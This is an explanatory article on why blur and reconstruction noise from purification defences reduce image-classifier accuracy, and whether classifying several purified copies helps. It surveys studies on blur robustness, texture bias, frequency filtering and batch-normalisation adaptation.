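# Blur and reconstruction noise in image classifiers: why accuracy falls, and whether classifying several purified copies helps

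## What are blur and reconstruction noise, and how do they reach a classifier?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as dog, truck or aeroplane. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs, and they make more mistakes on blurred pictures than on sharp ones. Blur is the loss of fine detail that occurs when neighbouring parts of an image are mixed together. Cameras cause it when the lens is out of focus or when something moves during the exposure. Some defences against deliberate tampering can also cause it, because they use a second network to redraw every picture before classification, and the redrawn picture is often blurrier than the original. It may also contain reconstruction noise, which covers every difference other than blur: artefacts, invented detail, and variation from one redrawing to the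 next.

Some defenses make several purified copies of each image, classify each copy and combine the predictions. Whether this helps depends on how blur and noise each affect the image, and on whether the errors come from the purifier or the classifier.

Part of the trouble is that blurred images are rare in ImageNet, a standard training collection. Its pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) point out in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, and people choose their better shots to upload. The usual accuracy tests use held-out pictures from the same collection, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a classifier will perform on worse photographs.

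### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually between 0 and 255. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, three per pixel. The classifier turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, the logit for "chicken" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "cat", which makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable (0.69 against 0.21).

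The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so damage to an image causes an error only if it leaves a wrong class with a higher logit than the right one. Otherwise, the damage narrows the gap between the right class's logit and the others and lowers the classifier's confidence.

Most of the work on blur uses convolutional networks, which compute their logits with small learned filters. A filter is a grid of weights, for example three by three. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position. A lecture from the University of Illinois describes this as judging local similarity, since the sum is large where the patch resembles the filter. According to teaching slides from the University of Pennsylvania, engineers designed filters such as edge detectors by hand until the late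 1980s, whereas a convolutional network learns the weights from data. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and so respond to larger patterns, and the last layer produces the logits.

### Blur as a weighted average

Blurring is the same operation with a different set of weights. Each pixel of the blurred image is a weighted average of the pixels around it in the sharp one, and the pattern of weights is called the blur kernel. Mathematicians call this operation convolution. The weights normally add up to one, so an evenly grey area keeps its brightness.

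Blur can weaken the response of a network's filters to edges. For example, the pixel values 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 form a sharp edge. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 100 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns the edge into 0, 33, 67, 100, and the same filter then gives about 33 in three places. The edge is three times as wide, and the filter responds to it a third as strongly.

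The shape of the kernel depends on the cause of the blur. Straight movement gives a line of weights, and a shaking camera gives an irregular path. Vasiljevic and colleagues use a disk with equal weights for an out-of-focus lens. They apply one kernel to the whole image, which is a simplification because the blur in a real photograph can vary with the distance of objects from the lens.

Much of the research uses a Gaussian kernel instead, whose weights follow the bell curve exp(−x²/2σ²), scaled to add up to one. The distance from the central pixel is x, and σ, the standard deviation in pixels, sets how wide the blur is. At a distance of 3σ the weight has fallen to about 1% of its central value, so a program can ignore pixels farther away. With that cutoff, a kernel with σ = 2 is 13 pixels wide.

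To see which details survive, imagine a pattern of light and dark stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Its frequency f is the number of complete cycles per pixel, so f = 0.1 means one light and one dark stripe in every ten pixels. Blur leaves the spacing alone and lowers the contrast. The share of contrast that survives at each frequency is the transfer function (strictly the modulation transfer function), which *Automatic Estimation of Modulation Transfer Functions* (2018) defines through just such a grating. For a Gaussian kernel it is

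exp(−2π²σ²f²).

The formula above comes from the Fourier transform of a Gaussian, or bell curve, which breaks the curve into frequencies. MIT's textbook chapter *Blur Filters* gives this transform as exp(−w²σ²/2), where w is the frequency in radians per pixel. One cycle is 2π radians, so substituting w = 2πf gives the formula.

At σ = 2 and f = 0.1 the exponent is −2π² × 4 × 0.01, or about −0.79, and 45% of the contrast survives. Doubling σ to 4 multiplies the exponent by four, to −3.16, and leaves about 4%. The same calculation for other stripes gives these values:

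| Stripe pattern | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle in 50 pixels (f = 0.02) | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| One cycle in 20 pixels (f = 0.05) | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| One cycle in 10 pixels (f = 0.1) | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| One cycle in 4 pixels (f = 0.25) | 29% | 0.7% | below 0.001% |

Blur leaves broad shapes almost unchanged but removes fine texture. Edges fall in between because a sharp edge contains both coarse and fine frequencies. *Gaussian Blur and Relative Edge Response* (Bergstrom, Conran and Messinger, 2023) derives that, after Gaussian blur, the brightness step between neighbouring pixels at an edge is about 1/(σ√(2π)) of the full step. The paper's measurements on synthetic edges fit this formula well once σ reaches about one pixel. The formula gives 20% of the full step at σ = 2 and 10% at σ = 4. Going from σ = 2 to σ = 4 therefore halves the step at an edge, but it cuts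 the contrast of the ten-pixel stripes to less than a tenth of its value at σ = 2.

Detail that blur has made faint can still be usable. If the ten-pixel stripes originally ran from black to white, they still span about 11 of the 255 brightness steps after a blur of σ = 4, and a network could in principle learn to use them. The four-pixel stripes span far less than one step, so rounding brightness to whole numbers removes them.

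The effect of a given σ depends on the size of the image, since σ = 4 hides far more of a picture 32 pixels wide than of one 384 pixels wide. Vasiljevic and colleagues therefore resize every test image to a common scale before blurring it. Blurs also accumulate, because the transfer functions of successive Gaussian blurs multiply. A photograph taken with a blur of σ = 2 and then redrawn with another blur of σ = 2 keeps only 21% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every ten pixels.

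Studies differ on how well a Gaussian describes real blur. Saadat (2026), in *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices*, calculates that it matches the defocus of ordinary cameras with a mean error below 1%. The calculation covers lenses focused at 1 to 100 metres and objects within 10% of that distance, and Saadat did no experiments. Bergstrom and colleagues simulated optical systems with lens errors, vibration and smear, fitted the closest Gaussian to each, and found that the fitted kernel often produced edges of a different sharpness. Both results can be true because Saadat models only defocus. When a neural network causes the blur, there is no lens to model, and a Gaussian σ is at best a rough measure of how much detail is lost.

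### Attackers and purifiers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier err. The change to each pixel value is usually capped. *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023), which introduces a defence named CARSO, uses a cap of 8 out of 255, or about 3% of the brightness range. People often cannot notice a change this small. An attacker with access to the network can compute its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes the values slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats.

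One family of defences, adversarial training, includes perturbed images in the classifier's training. Another puts a purifier in front of the classifier. The purifier is a model that reconstructs each input to remove any perturbation, and several kinds of generative model can serve as one.

The simplest is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image to a short code, and the decoder rebuilds an image from the code. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction, is as close to the original as the code allows. The code is too small to store every pixel, so it mostly holds features that many images share. A perturbation isn't one of those features, so the reconstruction tends to lose it, along with some of the true detail.

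The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder works from one code picked at random from it, so one input can lead to many reconstructions. We call each random purification of an input a draw. A plain autoencoder always returns the same reconstruction of a given input. VAE training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a fixed reference, commonly the standard normal distribution.

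A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate the random noise, of varying strength, that has been added to clean images, so that a program can subtract it. To create an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. To purify one, it adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect image and then denoises it step by step. The added noise covers the perturbation but leaves the main shapes visible. Too little noise lets some of the perturbation survive, while too much covers details that the model then has to invent. Because the added noise is random, a diffusion purifier also gives a different result each time it runs.

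### One image from attack to answer

Suppose a classifier with ten classes receives a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a dog. An attacker has shifted each of its 3,072 colour values by up to 8 steps. Without a defence, the classifier computes ten logits, the one for "cat" is the highest, and the classifier mislabels the dog as a cat.

When the purifier is a VAE, the encoder maps the image to a distribution over codes. The program samples one code at random, and the decoder turns it into 3,072 new values. Ideally, this removes the attacker's pattern, but it may also remove the texture of the fur and slightly change the shape of an ear. The classifier receives only this reconstruction. If it relied on fur to tell dogs from cats, the gap between the two logits is now narrower than it would be on the clean photograph, and a misshapen ear can be enough to change the prediction.

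Each further draw produces another reconstruction and another ten logits. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average of the logits, combines the results into one decision. CARSO takes eight draws per image. It also departs from the plain chain of purifier and classifier. The classifier first processes the suspect image, the decoder produces the eight reconstructions from the classifier's internal activations, and the same classifier then labels them.

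The purifier has to treat every input this way, because nobody knows in advance which images an attacker has changed. Researchers therefore measure both clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked, and a defence's clean accuracy loss is the number of percentage points by which it lowers that accuracy. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack whose changes to the image stay within a stated size limit. It is most informative when the attack is adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence. Even then, robust accuracy can be misleading because of gradient masking, where a defence looks robust only because the gradients that the attack follows are uninformative.

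### Two networks, two weaknesses

Someone who calls poor accuracy on reconstructions "typical of such architectures" may mean that autoencoders produce blurred images or that convolutional classifiers cannot cope with them. These are separate weaknesses. A classifier can also fail on blurred photos from an out-of-focus camera, with no autoencoder involved. Autoencoders can produce blurred images whether or not anyone classifies them, largely because training rewards them for averaging over the plausible details when the code doesn't specify which are correct.

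This distinction determines what to fix. The CARSO paper attributes the loss of clean accuracy partly to the purifier, because VAE decoders have known limits with complex images. Vasiljevic and colleagues studied ordinary blur without a purifier, and they attribute the loss to training the classifier only on sharp photographs, rather than to the information left in the image or the classifier's design. If both explanations are right, a better purifier and a better-trained classifier would each recover some of the loss.

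Blur and noise also need separate treatment once there are several draws. In a simplified model, draw number i of a clean image x is

rᵢ = k ∗ x + nᵢ,

where k is the blur kernel, ∗ stands for convolution and nᵢ is the reconstruction noise. The blurred image k ∗ x is the same in every draw, while nᵢ changes from one draw to the next. Real purifiers are less tidy, since a decoder may repeat the same artefact every time, and that part of the noise then behaves like the blur. But the model shows what repetition can change. If eight draws all carry a blur of σ = 4, each keeps about 4% of the contrast in the ten-pixel stripes, and so does their average, even though much of the noise cancels. A rule that combines logits instead of pixels still has only those eight blurred images to work from.

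## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on blurred images?

Convolutional networks trained on sharp photographs can lose half of their accuracy or more on blurred ones. ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, labels 76% of the sharp ImageNet test pictures correctly. Its accuracy falls to between about 26% and 39% on blurred versions of the same pictures, depending on the kind of blur, according to figures in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Two large models, each trained on more than a hundred million images, lost only about 4 to 10 percentage points in a 2026 test. That test used a different range of blur strengths, though, so we can't tell from these results exactly how much classifiers have improved.

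### The first tests

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes. They blurred each image with Gaussian kernels whose σ ranged from 1 to 9 pixels. In separate runs, they added noise, lowered the contrast or compressed the files more heavily.

Even moderate blur significantly reduced the accuracy of all four networks tested, and noise had a similar effect. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 10, on a scale where 100 is the original image.

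In one of Dodge and Karam's examples, the network VGG-16 correctly labels a sharp photograph of a Persian cat but labels it "toy poodle" after a blur of σ = 2. A blur of that strength removes the finest texture of the cat's fur but preserves its outline. They suspect that the networks rely on such textures to recognise objects.

In VGG-16, the first-layer filters responded almost identically to the sharp and blurred pictures of the cat, but the responses in the last convolutional layer were very different, so a small change at the start had grown as it passed through the network. This comparison used only one picture, but it suggests that a purifier could do more damage than one would expect from the visible difference between its input and output.

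### People and networks on the same pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, to check whether low scores on blurred pictures only meant that nobody could recognise the pictures any more. People and networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers added up the probabilities of the classes in each category and took the category with the highest total.

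The blur experiment used pictures converted to greyscale and blurred with a Gaussian filter, with σ from 1 to 40 pixels. At σ = 10, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast. Six people each judged 1,280 pictures. They saw each one for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and had 1.5 seconds to choose a category.

People handled blur clearly better than all three networks. People and networks scored about the same on grey pictures without blur, so the lack of colour doesn't explain the gap. The short viewing time doesn't explain it either, because it could only have lowered people's scores. However, only six people took part, and one was an author of the study.

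The networks also increasingly favoured a few of the 16 categories as the pictures got worse, while people continued to spread their answers fairly evenly. Such a bias would limit how much a majority vote over several purified copies can help, since copies with the same blur could all be given the same wrong label.

### Four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C

Both of these studies used Gaussian blur alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a broader test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures at five levels of severity. Four of the 15 are blurs. Defocus blur imitates a lens that is out of focus, glass blur a view through frosted glass, motion blur a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur a camera moving quickly towards the object. The benchmark is meant for testing networks that have not been trained on these kinds of damage.

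Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

error score = 100 × (sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

A score of 100 means a classifier makes as many errors as AlexNet, and a lower score means fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich also publish AlexNet's average error for each kind of damage, so a score can be converted to an accuracy. Under defocus blur, AlexNet misclassifies 82.0% of the pictures. ResNet-50 has a score of 75, so its error rate is 0.75 × 82.0%, or 61.5%, and its accuracy is 38.5%.

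The table below gives the published score for each blur and the accuracy calculated in this way. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the accuracies could be off by about half a point.

| Network | Accuracy on sharp pictures | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100 (18.0%) | 100 (17.4%) | 100 (21.4%) | 100 (20.2%) |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 89 (27.0%) | 98 (19.1%) | 90 (29.3%) | 90 (28.2%) |
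| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 84 (31.1%) | 91 (24.8%) | 87 (31.6%) | 89 (29.0%) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75 (38.5%) | 89 (26.5%) | 78 (38.7%) | 80 (36.2%) |

Newer networks did better on every blur, but they were also more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare how many percentage points of accuracy each network loses. Under defocus blur, ResNet-50 loses about 38 points and AlexNet about 39. Under glass blur, ResNet-50 loses about 50 and AlexNet 39. From comparisons like these across all 15 kinds of damage, they conclude that robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

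Counting the points lost makes accurate classifiers look worse because they have more points to lose, whereas AlexNet starts with only 56.5. ResNet-50, the newer network, keeps 51% of its original accuracy under defocus blur, while AlexNet keeps 32%. Under glass blur, the shares are 35% and 31%. By this measure, ResNet-50 is more robust to defocus blur but only slightly more robust to glass blur.

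Small changes in blur can also make a classifier switch its answer. In a companion test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. Their figures imply that ResNet-50 changed its top answer between neighbouring frames about 6% of the time with motion blur and about 4% of the time with zoom blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich tried two remedies that resemble parts of a purification defence. The first, cleaning each picture with a conventional noise filter before classification, raised ResNet-50's average error score over all 15 kinds of damage from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter stripped fine detail even from pictures that contained no noise, and that this slight extra blur outweighed the benefit. The second was to classify ten crops of each picture, five of them mirror images of the other five, and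 average the probabilities. This raised accuracy in general but gave no noticeable extra protection against damage. That is to be expected for blur, since every crop of a blurred picture is also blurred.

### Large pretrained models

Many current classifiers build on large vision models trained on images from the web. Such a model turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content, and a simpler step turns the embedding into a class. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models from two families, CLIP and DINOv2, and measured the classification accuracy of one from each. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from 400 million pictures with captions and classifies a picture by finding the class name with the most similar embedding. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million pictures without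 labels, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples assigns classes from its embeddings. The two models whose accuracy they measured are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, while some of the others are convolutional networks.

The next table gives their accuracy on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. The blur columns show averages over several blur strengths.

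| Test set | Model | Sharp | Defocus blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| ImageNet | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Food101 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 92.0% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Food101 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.3% |

On ImageNet, these two blurs reduced both models' accuracy more than any of the other seven changes in the study, which included noise, JPEG compression and fog. On Food101, only simulated frost reduced accuracy more. Blur is therefore still one of the more harmful common types of image damage, even for models that lose little accuracy overall.

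Liu and colleagues also measured how far each change moves the embedding, using the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the altered versions of a picture. A radius of 0 means no movement, and 1 is the maximum. For the version of CLIP in the table, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 under JPEG compression and 0.108 under defocus blur. For a smaller DINOv2 model, it was 0.038 and 0.146. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. This fits the logit explanation of errors, since the farther an embedding moves, the more likely a wrong class is to get a higher logit than the right one.

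DINOv2 loses 4.4 points under defocus blur and ResNet-50 loses about 38, but these figures are not directly comparable. Both come from ImageNet pictures. Liu and colleagues took their types of damage from ImageNet-C but chose their own range of strengths, and a milder range would account for part of the difference.

### Have the models already seen blur?

Training data may explain much of the improvement. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer serves its original purpose, which was to test networks on kinds of image damage absent from their training data. Large web collections such as LAION contain plenty of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, and Li and colleagues easily found examples that resemble those in ImageNet-C. A good score may therefore mean only that a model was trained on similar images.

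One benchmark tests models on unfamiliar damage by applying six specially designed distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small stickers. None of the six is a blur. The test uses 16 broad categories, and the main scores are averages over all six distortions and five levels of intensity.

The gap between models is much wider here than on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. A large vision transformer trained on LAION scored 57.3%, down from 99.8% on the undistorted images. The best model, from the EVA family, scored 67.5%. Two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

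The distorted pictures still held more information than the models used. After Li and colleagues trained the LAION transformer further on the six distortions, its average accuracy on them rose from 57% to about 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell by only 0.6 points.

Nineteen people took the same test. Their average score was 47.0% and the best was 55.2%, so the leading models did better than people overall. This was despite people having 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, compared with a fifth of a second in 2018. This result doesn't show whether people are still better at recognising blurred objects, because LAION-C contains no blur and the networks that lost to people in 2018 had learned only from ImageNet.

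A purifier's reconstructions contain blur, which is common in web training data, and artefacts that may be absent from it. A web-trained model's accuracy on blurred photographs could therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on reconstructions.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because these are frequent in their training data. But it lists motion blur and defocus blur among the corruptions that affect them more.

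The losses can be small. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of compact models on sets of 100 pictures with a Gaussian blur of σ = 2. Qwen-7B lost no accuracy, and the smaller Qwen-3B lost 4 percentage points. A model whose weights were stored in four bits each, to save memory, lost 3 points, while its 16-bit version lost none. Each point is one answer out of 100, so these differences could easily be chance. The main set also contained only pictures that two of the models had answered correctly when sharp, so it probably favours easy ones.

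In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 kinds of image damage and found that mild damage sometimes raised accuracy, because some wrong answers happened to change into right ones. They had deliberately picked images on which damage changes the models' predictions, so their finding applies to borderline cases.

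A model's text answers can also hide how much corruption harms its processing of the image. In *Response Wide Shut?*, corruption affected the final answers less than the earlier stages of processing, apparently because visual information reaches the answers poorly even when the image is clean. A model that makes little use of the image will lose little accuracy when the image gets worse. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) checks for this by also giving the model the question without any image. The benchmark covers 133 kinds and levels of damage, and it reports the largest drop in accuracy as well as the average, since an average can hide a few severe failures.

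### How the loss grows with the strength of the blur

Averages over several blur strengths also hide whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) reports a sudden fall in classifying small images of single cells. Accuracy stayed largely stable up to σ = 0.4 and dropped rapidly from σ = 0.8. Both blurs are very weak for ordinary photographs, but fine details can make up much of a tiny image. Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep more than 80% of their contrast at σ = 0.4 and only about 45% at σ = 0.8. Large pretrained models were more accurate than small convolutional networks on these images, with and without blur, but accuracy fell in much the same way for both.

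*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) reports how well three networks tell two classes of wheelchair apart in 194 test pictures. It uses macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class and averages those scores. Random guessing between two equally common classes gives about 0.5. When the pictures were blurred at σ = 4 after being resized for the network, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.60, ResNet-50 scored 0.52 and EfficientNet-B0 scored 0.48. Even ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional design (2022) that classified 92% of the sharp pictures correctly, did little better than guessing on the blurred ones.

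The effect of a given σ depends on whether the image is blurred before or after it is resized. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width also shrinks the blur, so σ = 4 before resizing is equivalent to about σ = 1 afterwards. The kernel can also differ between studies that report the same σ. Dodge and Karam cut off the bell curve at 2σ on each side, which reduces its actual spread by about 12%, whereas Geirhos and colleagues kept it up to 4σ. Readers therefore need the image size and processing steps as well as σ to judge how much detail a classifier had to work with.

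### Artificial blur and real photographs

The tests with known blur strengths all add blur to existing pictures by computer. Because the sharp and blurred versions show the same object with the same label, any difference in accuracy must come from the blur. Photographs that were already blurred when taken may also differ from sharp ones in subject, lighting or distance.

Because of the same control, the results predict accuracy in everyday use poorly. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to its five severities, while real cameras may produce mild blur far more often than severe blur. It also applies one kind of damage at a time, apart from some light JPEG compression. A photograph taken in dim light often has both motion blur from the long exposure and noise from the sensor, and the combination could reduce accuracy more than either alone.

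Real blur is also uneven. A lens focused on the background blurs the person in front of it, and a moving car can blur while the street stays sharp. This could make classification harder, because the object has lost detail, or easier, because the sharp background is a clue to what the object is. Tests that blur the whole image equally can't show which effect is stronger.

A purifier's blur differs from Gaussian or defocus blur because a decoder may keep the edges of a common object and smear an unusual texture beside it. Accuracy losses under those blurs therefore only roughly indicate how much purification lowers accuracy, and measuring the drop directly requires testing classifiers on the reconstructions themselves.

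## Is the weakness in the architecture or in the training?

Most of the weakness comes from the training. In the most direct test, a network lost 30 percentage points of accuracy to a strong blur and regained 26 of them after brief extra training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures, with no change to its design. The architecture, the layout of layers and operations that engineers choose before training, has a smaller effect. It influences which features a network learns from a given set of pictures and how easily damage to a picture disrupts them.

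### Texture and shape

Dodge and Karam suspected that networks recognise objects by their texture, which blur removes early. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the idea with 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

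Texture alone is enough for a fairly good score on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that can't use features larger than 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right class in its top five for 70.0% of the test images, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. Training on ImageNet therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn whole shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture could learn shapes by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer revealed the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time, which showed that the preference for texture had come from the training pictures.

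But this network did worse on blurred images. Its error score on ImageNet-C implies an accuracy of about 27% under defocus blur, compared with 39% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the gap arises because it was also less accurate on sharp photographs (60% against 76%), but it also kept a smaller share of that accuracy under blur (45% against 51%). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network had come to depend on sharp edges. Training on the original and repainted pictures together raised accuracy under defocus blur to about 43%.

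A preference for shape doesn't guarantee robustness to blur, because a network that recognises a cat by its outline can still fail when the outline is blurred.

### Fine detail that people barely see

Texture and sharp edges depend on high spatial frequencies, the fine-scale variation that blur removes first. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split images from CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes) into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. In eight examples, a ResNet-18 correctly labeled the high-frequency part, in which a person can make out almost nothing, but mislabeled the low-frequency part, which looks nearly identical to the original. These examples were selected, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

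In a second experiment, networks trained on only one of the two parts were tested on complete pictures. With the split at one particular frequency, the network trained on the coarse part scored 75.2%, while the one trained on the fine part scored 10.0%, no better than guessing. The coarse part is therefore the better guide to the class. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on normal pictures learn it first and pick up the fine detail later, as they reduce the remaining errors.

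In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) describe an earlier experiment in which they gradually changed the training pictures from blurry to clear. The networks could recognise blurry objects at the start, but they quickly lost this ability as they learned to use fine detail.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a network with a low-pass filter in front of it. The filter removes fine detail by deleting all frequencies above a limit. The table compares this network's accuracy with that of an ordinary network of the same design.

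| Test pictures | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 96.3% | 92.4% | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 41.9% | 60.0% |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 89.9% | 36.6% | 41.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. Its accuracy under blur is higher here than on the published ImageNet-C images, presumably because Yin and colleagues left out the JPEG compression.

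The filter raised accuracy under glass blur by 31 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, even though a filter can only remove information. The ordinary networks must therefore have been failing on pictures that still held enough information to classify. They had learned to depend on details that the blur altered. However, the filter lowers accuracy by 4 to 5 points on sharp pictures, and by more in fog, which mainly changes the low frequencies.

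More varied training can improve accuracy on blurred pictures without lowering it on sharp ones. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image changes applied during training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 88.4%, almost as much as the filter did. It also slightly improved accuracy on sharp pictures. It helped less on ImageNet, where accuracy rose by 4 points under defocus blur and fell by nearly 3 under zoom blur.

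An attacker can get around the filter by using the frequencies it lets through, since Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are sensitive to added patterns at all but the lowest frequencies. For the same reason, blurring the input is not reliable protection for a purifier.

### Shifted feature statistics

Blur also disturbs the network's internal scaling. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both values come from the training pictures and stay fixed afterwards. Later layers depend on receiving values in the usual range.

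Suppose an edge filter's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 on sharp pictures, and blur lowers these to 4 and 2. An output of 8 is unusually strong for a blurred picture, at two standard deviations above the mean. But the network still normalizes with the sharp-picture mean and standard deviation, which turns 8 into (8 − 10)/4 = −0.5, so the next layer receives a strong edge as a slightly weak one.

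In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) corrected this by remeasuring the mean and variance on the damaged pictures, without using labels or changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's average accuracy over the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently reports a significant gain from the same correction.

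A handful of pictures gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues blend the new mean with the old one:

blended mean = (N × old mean + n × new mean) / (N + n).

Here n is the number of damaged pictures, and N sets how much weight the old mean gets. The variance follows the same rule. With N = 16, correcting with a single picture lowered ResNet-50's average error score from 76.7 to 71.4. The full correction lowered it to 62.2, and 16 to 32 pictures were enough to get most of that gain.

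These results suggest that both the architecture and the training data contribute to the weakness. ResNet-50 scored 72.4 with a kind of normalisation that doesn't store statistics from training, so batch normalisation does make the standard network somewhat more fragile. But the correction stopped helping when the training set was large enough. A ResNeXt-101, a related design, improved from 66.6 to 56.7 with the correction when it was trained on ImageNet alone. After pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, it scored 51.7 without the correction and 51.6 with it.

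Joshi, Haney and colleagues (2024) show such a shift in *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring*. They used two ResNet-18 networks, one trained to recognise objects and one to recognise scenes, and blurred only the object in each photograph. In a two-dimensional plot, the object network's features for the blurred pictures had all moved in the same direction, away from those for the sharp pictures. The scene network's features barely moved, as expected, because the background was still sharp.

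A shift shared by all pictures is easier to correct than one that scatters them, because the same adjustment works for every picture. But the plot covers only a few classes, and a two-dimensional plot can leave out much of the scatter. Joshi and colleagues also combined the two networks into one classifier. It was more accurate than the object network alone even when the whole picture was blurred, particularly when the classes had clearly different backgrounds.

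### The same network, trained on blur

These explanations all concern networks trained on sharp pictures, so the same architecture might do better with different training. Vasiljevic and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014.

They measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five most probable. They resized each picture so that its shorter side was 384 pixels, blurred it, and shrank it to 256 pixels for the network. A defocus blur with a radius of 8 pixels therefore had a radius of about 5 in the network's input. This blur cut VGG-16's accuracy from 90.88% to 60.97%.

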